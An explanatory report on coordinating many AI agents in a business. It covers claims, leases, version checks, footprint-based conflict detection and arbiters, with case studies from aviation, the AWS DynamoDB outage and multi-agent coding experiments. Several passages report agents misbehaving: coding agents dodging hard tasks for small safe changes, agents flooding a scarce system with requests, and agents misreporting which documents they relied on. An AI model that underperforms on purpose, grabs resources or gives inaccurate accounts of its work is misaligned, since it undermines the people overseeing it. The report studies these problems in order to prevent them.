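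In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), former Army officer Scott Snook attributed much of the shootdown to "practical drift". ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, quotes his definition of the term as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". The other accounts include several examples. The written rules said that no aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exception for their frequent trips to Zakhu, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. AWACS crews were supposed to hand aircraft over to a second controller at the boundary. Leveson and colleagues suggest that they had stopped doing this for helicopters probably because the trips into the zone were so short. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had corrected them. These habits seemed safe because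 the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

One F-16 squadron did have the helicopters' flight plans. Its leader had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The operation's commander flew with that squadron, saw the helicopters listed at its briefings, and assumed that every squadron had the same list.

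A complete schedule might not have saved the helicopters. An Air Force official counted over 130 mistakes, and the F-15 pilots failed to report the unknown aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop them. But the operation's commanders evidently thought the schedule mattered, because they added helicopter flight times to the daily order within 24 hours.

An agent that claimed "checkout servers, tonight, as required" would give other agents about as little information as the Black Hawks' entry gave the F-15 pilots. The retailer's software can reject a claim that has no end time, and the servers can refuse a change that has no claim. These checks don't loosen through habit, but people can still add exceptions to them. If operations let the reliability agent skip claims during a rush of orders without telling the software team, the retailer would repeat the mistake made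 over the trips to Zakhu.

### How drone operators share flight plans

Companies that fly delivery drones have much the same difficulty as the Army's helicopter crews, since they may not know the details of a flight until shortly before take-off. They can get around it by sharing each plan as they make it. The standards body ASTM International sets out the procedure, called strategic coordination, in its standard F3548:

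1. The operator's planning software describes the flight as one or more volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and end time.
2. It queries a shared directory to learn which other operators have plans nearby, and fetches those plans from their software.
3. It compares the plans. Two of them conflict if their volumes overlap in both space and time.
4. If there is a conflict, it adjusts the route or the departure time and compares again.
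5. It publishes the finished plan so that other operators can find it. The directory refuses if a relevant plan has changed since the query.

A flight with higher priority, such as an emergency medical delivery, may cross a volume that another operator has already reserved. The other operator's software receives a notice, and that operator has to adapt. If two flights have equal priority, the later one normally has to plan around the earlier one. Regulators decide which flights get priority. The retailer should similarly set each agent's priority in the register, because departments that could choose their own would soon mark everything urgent.

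European rules for this kind of coordination have applied since January 2023. In airspace that a national authority has designated as "U-space", a drone operator needs authorisation for each flight, and the service that grants it must check for overlaps with other flights. Certain special operations have priority, and requests of equal priority are handled in order of arrival. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas in 2024 by exchanging flight plans. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, including a requirement to coordinate flights in advance.

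First come, first served rewards operators for reserving more than they need. An agent could do the same by claiming all 20 checkout servers when it needs only five. The limits in the retailer's register would help, because they allow the deployment agent to change only five at a time.

### Coding agents that claimed their tasks

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried claims on a much larger scale. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin described the company's attempts to have hundreds of agents work on one program. At first all the agents had equal rank. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, which keeps everyone else out until its holder releases it, prevented two agents from taking the same task.

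Agents held locks for too long or did not release them, and some failed while holding one. Others tried to take locks they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

Leases would have fixed some of this. A lock that expires is released even if an agent forgets to release it, and agents cannot bypass the lock if the file rejects changes from anyone who doesn't hold it. The waiting is a separate problem. Lin does not say exactly what each lock covered, but if one lock guarded the whole file, every agent had to queue for it, even to claim a task no other agent wanted. In that case, separate claims for each task would have shortened the queue.

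Cursor then dropped the locks and let agents read files freely, but rejected a change if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents started avoiding difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. The company finally divided the work between planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out without coordinating with one another. Hundreds of workers could then add code to the same program with few conflicts.

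In one test, such a team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The company's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, 2026). Lin gives no counts of conflicts under the three arrangements, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing the locks and how much from the planners.

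Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, got further with a very simple system of claims, which he described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. He had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, with a name such as "parse_if_statement", to a shared folder. If two agents tried to add the same file, the version-control system accepted the first and forced the second to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its code with everyone else's and deleted its file. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

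This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen agents was no more useful than running one.

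Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and different selections led the agents to different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so he needed another method to find those pairs.

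Neither experiment ran the same project without claims for comparison. Carlini's agents had frequent merge conflicts despite the task files, though they could usually resolve them themselves. Claiming a task can stop two agents from starting the same job, but two differently named jobs may still change the same line of code. To detect that overlap in advance, an agent has to claim the things it will change, as in the retailer's example.

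### Copies that choose alike

The kernel bug would have attracted 16 human programmers too, but agents often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model at the same time. Each could give its branch, a separate line of work on the code, any name it liked, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the company asked a group of agents to each make something impressive. Although they could talk to each other, over half chose to build either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light.

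Agents that make similar choices can overwhelm a system that hands out claims. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent may have improved its own chances by asking more often, but their combined requests were far more than the system could handle.

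With a waiting list, an agent that finds a server taken would keep its place and get a message when its turn came, so it would have no reason to ask repeatedly. The system can also ignore requests that come too quickly and make agents wait for random periods before they try again. A program should choose those periods, since copies of one model might well all pick the same "random" number. The program should also number the claims, in case several agents give theirs the same name.

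Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. The retailer's cost and security agents have such different jobs that they will rarely try to do the same thing for the same reason. James Robinson's imagined case of six agents acting on one suspicious email is more worrying, because they might use the same model, have similar instructions and be responding to the same message.

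### When an agent cannot say what it will do

Many agents work out what to do as they go, so they can hardly list their actions in advance. An agent asked to find out why the checkout is slow may end up changing a server setting, a database or nothing at all. Cursor's engineers first thought that planning ahead would be too rigid, because the right way to divide a large project is not obvious at the start. Similarly, the Black Hawks' entry in the daily order was "as required" because the Army's helicopter missions had to respond to each day's needs.

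An agent usually knows what it will do next, so it can claim what it needs for that step for ten minutes, then file another claim before it touches anything new. This works like incident command's 12-hour operational period, but lasts only a few minutes. Suppose the deployment agent discovers at 3:06 that the new checkout needs a change to the layout of the customer database. It tries to claim the database and learns that the records agent has claimed it until 3:12 to correct addresses. The deployment agent can finish the servers that don't depend on the change and return to the database later. The helicopter crews did something similar when they radioed the AWACS before leaving Zakhu. Their update failed because the controller did not understand the destination and nobody passed it on to the fighters.

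Agents that claim resources one at a time can deadlock. The deployment agent may hold the servers while it waits for the database, which the records agent holds while it waits for a server. If both keep renewing their leases, neither will ever finish. A limit on total lease time would eventually let one of them proceed, but an agent that stops halfway through its task may leave partial changes to clean up.

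Claims also take time, and requiring them for everything has little benefit. Cursor's workers and Carlini's agents could usually resolve conflicts in code themselves, and programmers can restore an earlier version of a file. The retailer should start by requiring claims for the checkout servers and the customer database, where a mistake can reach customers before anyone can undo it.

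## Detecting conflicts between actions

The retailer's claims can prevent a conflict when two agents name the same resource for the same ten minutes. But agents can also conflict when they act at different times or change different things, so the retailer has to look for more than matching claims.

### Five types of conflict

Mobile phone networks have long had automatic programs that adjust the same radio settings for different purposes, and the industry's standards already cover some coordination between them. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, apply that experience to AI agents. They published the text in June as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months, and it reports no experiments. Its five types of conflict could all happen at the retailer:

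| Type | What happens | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | No arrangement can satisfy both demands | The cost agent must keep the checkout servers at least 50% busy, and the reliability agent must keep them at most 40% busy |
| Soft contradiction | The demands pull against each other, but both may be achievable | Finance wants the servers to cost under $300 a night, and operations wants pages to load within two seconds |
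| Ordering conflict | The result depends on which agent acts first | If the records agent corrects an address before the deployment agent splits the address field, the correction survives; if it does so afterwards, the correction goes into a field that no program reads |
| Conflict of effect | The agents change different resources, but one change spoils the other | The reliability agent adds servers to speed up the checkout, while the records agent runs a huge batch of corrections that slows the database behind it |
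| Conflict with a standing rule | An action meets a limit that somebody set outside the agents | The register lets the reliability agent run 40 servers, but an administrator capped the hosting account at 30 two years ago |

A hard contradiction ends only when somebody withdraws or changes a demand. In a soft one, whether both demands can be met depends largely on the numbers and the day. The retailer might easily meet both the $300 limit and the two-second target on a quiet Tuesday, but be unable to on the busiest shopping day of the year. Conflicts with a standing rule pose a different difficulty because there is no second agent to negotiate with.

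Janz and colleagues trace all five types of conflict to actions. An agent that only observes and reports cannot conflict with anyone directly, although a wrong report may lead other agents to act badly. The retailer can leave such agents out of the comparison, which should make its work easier.

They think the choice of detection method depends less on the type of conflict than on whether it is visible in the plans or appears only when the actions run. A simple program could compare the 50% and 40% targets before either agent started work, but no program could tell from the $300 limit and the two-second target whether tonight's orders will make the two incompatible. In *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, the slides for a talk on the draft, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) list hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and standing rules as mostly visible in plans. They expect soft contradictions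 and conflicts of effect to appear mostly in operation.

The slides also state that most conflicts in live operation belong to this second group, so a company that only inspects plans would miss most of them. They give no counts to support this. The claim may be truer of radio networks, where almost everything affects its neighbours, than of 60 agents doing office work.

### Stale reads and lost updates

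A common result of bad timing is what database engineers call a stale read, in which an agent acts on information that another agent has since changed. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of an agent that reads a configuration file and writes a program for the server addresses it lists. Meanwhile, a second agent updates the file, so the finished program uses the old addresses.

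In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a document or record, change different parts of it, and each save a full copy. The second save erases the first agent's change without any error message. At the retailer, the records agent might correct a customer's postcode while a marketing agent notes that the same customer has unsubscribed. If each saves the full record, the customer ends up with either the wrong postcode or unwanted emails.

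Long reasoning makes both problems more likely, because other agents can alter a file several times while one agent thinks.

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers blame on poor communication between agents are really conflicts of this sort. Their best evidence comes from a coding system called CAID. Teams of agents scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy of the files and the system checked changes before merging them. Teams that shared one set of files scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% of a single agent. Conflicts would explain these results well, although the checks before merging may have helped too. Another system, CodeR, solved 22% of its problems with a chart of which tasks depended on which, and 10% without it. The chart may have helped by improving planning as much as by reducing conflicts.

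*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not support the position paper's claim that conflicts make up 67.1% of failures in that benchmark. The two papers share three authors. In *Silo-Bench*, groups of two to 100 agents, all using open models, worked on puzzles in which each agent held part of the data. The researchers classified about 300 runs and found that agents had submitted answers too early in 37.2% of them and had failed to agree on an answer in 29.9%. The position paper adds these percentages to get 67.1%, but both are shares of all the classified runs, including the 153 successful ones, and 67 runs had both problems. In total, 135 runs, or about 45%, had at least one of the two problems.

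It is also doubtful whether these failures were conflicts. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. It had too little information, but no other agent had changed a shared resource while it was thinking.

A third figure, 36.9% of failures in an audit of other systems, covers misalignment between agents in general, not only clashes over a shared resource. Yang and colleagues leave rigorous testing to future work and acknowledge that current benchmarks cannot separate failures of timing from failures of ability. Nobody seems to know how often agents conflict in ordinary use.

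### Two successful agents and a faulty image

A better-documented case comes from *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which records two agents working on a live cluster, a group of servers managed together. A faulty update had put the wrong image (the packaged copy of a program) on three services, geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every service with the wrong image and restore the right one. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of geo that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The canary was supposed to have the same image as geo.

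| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place | Three services have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the services | A plans to repair three services; the canary does not exist yet |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B now relies on the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from that image | The canary has the bad image, and A's list is out of date |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | Geo has the right image, but the canary still has the bad one |

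Both agents reported success. The canary was not yet running on any server, so it would not have triggered an alarm until the release sent customers to it.

One can tell whether timing caused the fault by comparing the result with those of the two serial orders, in which one agent finishes before the other starts. If A had gone first, B would have copied geo's repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary in its list as a fourth faulty service and repaired it. The canary gets the right image in both cases, so neither order can produce the fault seen on the cluster.

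The agents were already changing separate things: A changed only existing services, and B only created a new one. Each went wrong because of something it had read. The retailer's policy of dividing resources among agents stops them from overwriting each other's work, but it does not prevent this kind of mistake. The retailer also cannot give each agent a private copy of a live cluster and merge the copies later, as programmers do with code.

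Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have acted the same way, because every reading was accurate when the agent took it. That seems slightly too strong, since A's closing check listed the canary and A decided it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image.

The canary was one of ten pairs of tasks in their study, half from office work and half from server repair. They ran each pair ten times without coordination, and only 13% of the runs satisfied the rules for a correct result. They had chosen the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so ordinary pairs should succeed much more often.

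### Comparing footprints

The footprint of an action is the set of resources it reads and the set it changes. Two actions may conflict when one changes something that the other reads or changes. If R₁ and W₁ are the sets that the first action reads and writes, and R₂ and W₂ are those of the second, there is a possible conflict when either of these is true:

- W₁ has a member in common with R₂ or W₂.
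- W₂ has a member in common with R₁ or W₁.

Two actions that only read the same resource never conflict.

On the cluster, A read the list of services and changed three images, while B read geo's image and added a service to the list. Their footprints therefore overlap twice, because A changed the image that B had read and B changed the list that A had read. A program that compared only the agents' changes would have found neither overlap.

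The list of services has to count as a resource too. A could not have named the canary in its footprint before 6.1 seconds, because the canary did not exist yet, but it could have named the list. Lyu and colleagues handle this by arranging resources in a tree, with groups such as a cluster above the individual items. The retailer could register "all checkout servers" above servers 1 to 20, so that the footprint of an agent that has read the whole group overlaps with that of any agent that adds a server to it.

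The deployment agent's claim listed the servers it intended to change. For conflict detection, each of the retailer's claims should also list what the agent has read and is relying on.

### How often agents overlap

A rough calculation shows why a large fleet cannot count on luck. Suppose that the retailer has 500 shared resources, and that each of its 60 agents picks one at random. Each of the 1,770 pairs of agents has a 1 in 500 chance of picking the same resource. On average, about 3.5 pairs will overlap. The chance that all 60 agents pick different resources is:

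499/500 × 498/500 × … × 441/500 ≈ 0.025

The chance of at least one overlap is therefore about 97% with 60 agents, compared with 2% with five. A company that has run five agents for months without trouble has learned very little about whether 60 would work without conflicts.

The calculation assumes that all the agents work at once, that each uses exactly one resource, that all resources are equally popular, and that the agents choose independently. None of these assumptions is quite true. Agents usually need several resources, many of them want the same few, and copies of one model tend to choose alike, which makes overlaps more likely. Dividing resources between departments makes overlaps less likely.

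If only six of the 60 agents are active at once, the chance of an overlap at a given moment falls to about 3%. But if six agents make a new choice every ten minutes, the chance of at least one overlap during an eight-hour night is still about 76%.

Many overlaps are also harmless. If all 60 agents are active but only one in five changes its resource and the rest only read, the chance of at least one possible conflict is about 70%. The exact percentages matter less than the number of pairs, which roughly quadruples when the number of agents doubles.

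### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a check whose result was out of date helped make a large database service unreachable. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents, but they worked independently on shared records much as AI agents do.

The service was DynamoDB, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A customer's computer reaches it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should answer for each name. Three Enactors apply the plans, running independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

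Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the names one by one. The trouble in the Northern Virginia region developed like this:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it, but had to retry several names and fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor picked up one of these newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
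4. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, when the plan was still new.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for that name disappeared.

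This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to intervene. Engineers identified the DNS entries as the cause at 12:38 a.m. and restored them all by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as their computers discarded the old entries.

Other services took much longer to recover. The system that starts new servers holds a lease on each physical machine, and many of these leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When the system tried to renew them, there were so many that the work timed out, and engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 the next afternoon. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

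Two software engineers have since reproduced the fault in simplified form. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled a system with one Planner and two Enactors and tested it with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of steps. The checker found a sequence that broke his rule that a plan in use must never be deleted. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, the slower one applies plan 3, and the faster one then resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Younas removed the fault by making the check and the change a single step that no other program could interrupt.

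A second model, in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), had no fault when an Enactor did all its work in one step. The fault appeared when receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up were separate steps. Both models were built with knowledge of the outage and rely on guesses about details that AWS has not published. They still show that the sequence of events in AWS's account is enough on its own to cause the failure.

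### Checking the version at the moment of writing

The usual protection is a version number on every record. An agent notes the number when it reads the record and sends the number back with its change. The database compares it with the current number and makes the change only if the two match. The comparison and the change have to be one step, or another agent could update the record between them.

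To illustrate with invented plan numbers, the slow Enactor would have read that plan 107 was in use and prepared to replace it with plan 108. By the time it reached DynamoDB's name, the other Enactor had installed plan 131. The database would have compared 107 with 131 and refused the change because they differed. AWS's own check was nearly the same, but it ran too early.

Version checks add little overhead. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) notes that web servers have had a standard way to do them since 1999. Cursor's coding agents worked under a similar rule after the company dropped its locks. Version checks also prevent lost updates. If the marketing agent saves the customer's record first, the record's version goes from 12 to 13. The database then rejects the records agent's change because it still carries the number 12, and the records agent has to read the record again before it adds the postcode.

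At Amazon, a version check would have blocked the late plan, but not a new plan that was wrong. If the Planner had produced a plan with no addresses, an Enactor could have installed it with a valid version number. The clean-up also needed its own check, because it deleted plans based on their age. If an engineer had deliberately gone back to an old plan, the clean-up might have deleted it.

The retailer's night-long loop would also pass every version check, because the cost agent and the reliability agent both read the current number of servers each time they act.

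An ordinary version check would have missed the faulty canary as well. When B created the canary at 6.1 seconds, geo's image had not changed since B read it. When A repaired geo at 8.2 seconds, no other agent had changed geo. To catch the problem, the system would have had to check whether anything an agent relied on had changed, including the list of services. With that check, the system would have refused A's repairs because B had changed the list at 6.1 seconds. A would then have read the list again and found the fourth faulty service.

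Khan's S-Bus system performs this wider check. It sits between the agents and their shared documents, and records every document an agent fetches. When the agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the save if any of those documents has changed since the agent fetched it. Khan tested this with groups of four agents that planned data systems for businesses such as banks and hospitals, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on something another agent had already changed, compared with none of 638 with the check on.

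The 92% rate mostly reflects the design of the test, in which four agents kept writing at the same time to four documents that depended on one another. The rate was nearly the same in all eight fields of business, which Khan also attributes to the design. He did not measure whether the stale information made the plans worse.

When many agents want to change the same record, refusing changes can force them to retry many times. In a test with 32 agents, Khan found that an agent had to allow for 28 attempts to have a 95% chance of success. An ordinary program can make that many attempts in a moment, but an AI agent might have to think for a minute before each one.

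A version number can show that a text has changed, but not whether the new text makes sense. Checking that each save relies on current information can even make contradictions more common. When several agents wrote one document together, a judge model found contradictions in every document they produced with this check, and in 85.6% of those they produced without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that contradicted each other, while without it later saves erased some of the contradictions.

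### Detecting conflicts of effect

When the reliability agent adds checkout servers and the records agent corrects addresses, their footprints may not overlap. The actions can still conflict because both affect the load on the database, which neither agent is trying to change. The retailer can look for such conflicts by setting rules for the whole system, rehearsing actions, or checking the results afterwards.

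A rule that must always hold is called an invariant. The retailer might require that at least 12 checkout servers are running, that nobody shuts down a server under investigation, and that every paid order has a delivery address. A program can test these rules after every change, whichever agent made it, and for some rules it can test a proposed change before allowing it. However, people have to think of the rules. Younas began with a more complicated rule and arrived at "the active plan must never be deleted", which now looks obvious, only when he reread AWS's report on the outage. Past incidents and near misses are therefore a good place to find invariants.

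The same outage also produced a conflict of effect. Later that morning, AWS's systems were putting new servers into service before the servers' network settings had arrived. An automatic health check could not reach them, so it removed working equipment from DNS, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic move away from whole groups of data centres and took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic move. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across servers, can remove in this way. Such a limit is an invariant that works even if nobody foresees why health checks might fail.

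Rehearsing actions can reveal conflicts that nobody has written a rule for. Janz and colleagues recommend testing combinations of actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, and carrying out only those that pass. The retailer could copy its checkout and database, replay the orders from a busy evening, and let the reliability and records agents make their changes together. If pages load more slowly than before, the records agent can wait until morning. Testing each agent separately would miss this conflict, because each change is fine by itself.

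A rehearsal can miss a conflict if the simulated copy is inaccurate. The draft describes a mobile network in which four automatic functions help to raise the capacity of one slice, a part of the network reserved for certain traffic. The radio function takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, but the function that controls the routes between sites needs seconds or minutes to adjust. Meanwhile, admission control lets in more users. Until the slowest function has adjusted, users of the neighbouring slice get poor service, although all four functions have worked correctly. A copy in which every change took effect immediately would probably not show this problem. Janz and colleagues accept that people have to establish case by case how far they can trust a copy.

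Rehearsal also takes time, and the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. Sixty agents form 34,220 groups of three. The retailer would have time to rehearse large changes to the checkout and the customer database, but not every correction to a postcode.

For everything else, it can check the effect after the action. The cost agent would record the result it expected, such as 16 running servers, and a separate program would later compare this with the actual result. It is safer to check the whole period, because a single check can miss a conflict. Fifteen minutes after the first shutdown, there were 20 servers again, and a check would have detected the mismatch. By 25 minutes, the cost agent had shut down four more, so a single check then would have found 16 and passed.

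By then, the harm may already have happened. If six agents made changes in the minutes before the checkout slowed down, it can also be hard to tell which change caused the slowdown. Janz and colleagues therefore prefer rehearsal when there is time for it, and use the later check to catch what the rehearsal missed.

### False alarms and wrong footprints

Agents read far more than they need. They search whole folders and list every service in a cluster before they decide what to do, and everything they read is included in their footprints. In one run of the canary task, B began by surveying the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs registered as a conflict with B's work, although only the repair to geo mattered. Lyu and colleagues think that most overlaps with this broad reading are harmless, for instance when one agent adds a line to a log that another has scanned.

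When a person has to check each alert, false alarms can lead them to miss a real conflict. A duty engineer who gets 50 harmless alerts a night will probably not read the next one very closely.

Smaller resources reduce the number of alarms. Two agents that edit different functions in the same code file will set off an alarm if the whole file counts as one resource, but not if each function counts separately. If one function depends on the other, though, the narrower footprints will miss a real conflict. The retailer can use different sizes for different actions. The records agent's footprint can name individual customers, while the footprint of a change to the database's layout should cover all of them.

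A footprint can also be too small because someone declared it wrongly. Shutting down a checkout server also erases its memory, which the security team may want to examine, and perhaps the baskets of customers who are still shopping. On a cluster, one command can set off further changes that don't appear in its text. In CoAgent, whoever builds a tool therefore declares its footprint, and the agents that use it only fill in the blanks, such as the name of the service. This prevents an agent from understating what an action will do. But if the tool's builder forgets the shopping baskets, every agent that uses the tool will overlook them too.

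The retailer can find many of these mistakes by comparing the declared footprint with the changes in its servers' logs. Reading is harder to track, because an agent can rely on something it read an hour ago. When Khan compared the documents that agents mentioned in one step with those they had fetched, the fetches accounted for only 26.1% of the mentions. In a later test, keeping the log for the whole session raised the figure to 99.8%. But the longer log includes documents the agent fetched and never used, which leads to more false alarms. It also misses any fact that an agent learned from another agent's message.

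Asking the agents what they used is a poor substitute. Khan's agents listed the documents they used for each step, and he had a sample of 400 entries checked. A judge model classified 32% of the reported uses as not real, and a human reviewer put the figure at 49%.

Because detection can miss conflicts and raise false alarms, the retailer should decide which error is less harmful for each resource. A missed conflict at the checkout can lose orders, so broad footprints make sense there, even if they cause some false alarms. Narrow footprints are probably good enough for code that programmers can restore from an earlier version.

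## Resolving a detected conflict

Suppose the retailer's software detects that the deployment agent is about to split the address field while the records agent is halfway through 200 address corrections. The software can refuse the split, make the deployment agent wait, or cancel the corrections and have the records agent start again with the new fields. It can let both agents carry on and have the records agent repair the corrections the split spoiled, or it can undo both changes and repeat them in the right order. Alternatively, the two agents can negotiate, or an arbiter (a separate program or agent that settles conflicts) can decide for them.

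Waiting is the obvious choice here if the corrections need only a few more minutes. Other conflicts need other methods, most of which work only if everyone involved already knows who gives way.

### Matching the method to the conflict

Janz and colleagues recommend different methods for their five types of conflict. At the retailer, their advice would look roughly like this:

| Type of conflict | Suitable methods | At the retailer |
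|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | Refuse one demand and return it to its owner, or apply a rule of precedence | The software rejects finance's 50% target because operations' 40% target is already in force |
| Soft contradiction | Weigh the demands against each other, negotiate, or share out the resource by priority | An arbiter picks the number of servers for a busy night |
| Ordering conflict | Make one agent wait | The deployment agent splits the address field after the corrections |
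| Conflict of effect | Rehearse the actions together, then check the result | The records agent postpones its huge batch until morning |
| Conflict with a standing rule | Apply precedence, or treat the rule as a demand that somebody owns | Operations asks whoever now manages the hosting account to raise the 30-server cap |

Janz and colleagues leave stale reads to the systems that keep data up to date. An agent that has acted on old information can start again or repair the affected part. If two changes have already happened in the wrong order, the system can undo them and reapply them in the right order.

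Resolving a soft contradiction requires measuring both demands on a common scale. Suppose that on a busy night 14 servers cost $290 and load pages in 2.6 seconds, while 18 servers cost $350 and load them in 2.0. Neither choice meets both the $300 limit and the two-second target. If each extra tenth of a second loses the retailer $20 in profit, the four additional servers cost $60 and save $120. If it loses only $5, they save $30, which is less than they cost. An arbiter can do this arithmetic instantly, but someone has to supply the figure for lost profit. Janz and colleagues warn that a formula for combining demands can hide such business decisions.

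Negotiation lets agents trade concessions without revealing the most they would concede. This is useful between companies, but the retailer's departments have little reason to hide their limits from one another. Talking also does not guarantee a good result, as Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget experiment showed.

Agents could also bid for scarce resources. Janz and colleagues think that markets work well when many agents have private valuations and no authority they all trust, but not for disputes over which goals to pursue. They cite a theoretical result that a decentralised market can match a fully informed planner when services depend on one another in simple, tree-like ways. When the dependencies are more complex, prices may never settle. The retailer has little need for a market because its chief executive can act as the trusted authority.

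Janz and colleagues expect organisations to combine methods. Fixed limits exclude unacceptable actions, a decision method chooses among the rest, and a rehearsal tests the choice. If something still goes wrong, the system restores the last configuration that worked and pages an operator.

### When to use an arbiter

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers on using arbiters in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. Unlike a lead agent, which handles every proposal, this arbiter acts only when there is a conflict. AWS warns that sending every interaction through the arbiter would create a bottleneck.

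The arbiter follows three kinds of policy. If agents compete for a resource, it uses an order of priority. If they reach conflicting decisions, it compares how confident they are. If an action breaks a rule, it issues instructions for undoing the action. AWS recommends storing these policies outside the arbiter so that people can correct a bad one quickly. Conflicts that the arbiter cannot settle go to a person.

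Priorities are the most useful of the three for the retailer. Confidence is a weak basis for a decision because the cost and reliability agents could be equally certain, and both could be right by their own targets. Janz and colleagues also list badly calibrated confidence among the general risks of AI agents.

Another weakness of AWS's arbiter is that it runs only when an agent calls it. The cost and reliability agents would never have called it, because neither detected a failure. The retailer should therefore let its detection software call the arbiter as well. AWS does recommend monitoring which pairs of agents conflict most often, and these two would rank first after a night of undoing each other's work.

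### The Überlingen collision, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner were both flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. They collided, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

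A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and a delayed Airbus on another radio frequency also needed his attention. Technical work that night had cut off his main telephone line for several minutes and disabled his radar's visual conflict warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning on his own equipment but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

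Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision warning system that works independently of ground controllers. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems exchange messages and choose opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call such an instruction a resolution advisory.

The last minute went as follows, in Universal Time, two hours behind local time:

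| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS announces "climb, climb" as the crew begins to descend | TCAS announces "descend, descend", and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS announces "increase descent" |
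| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS announces "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

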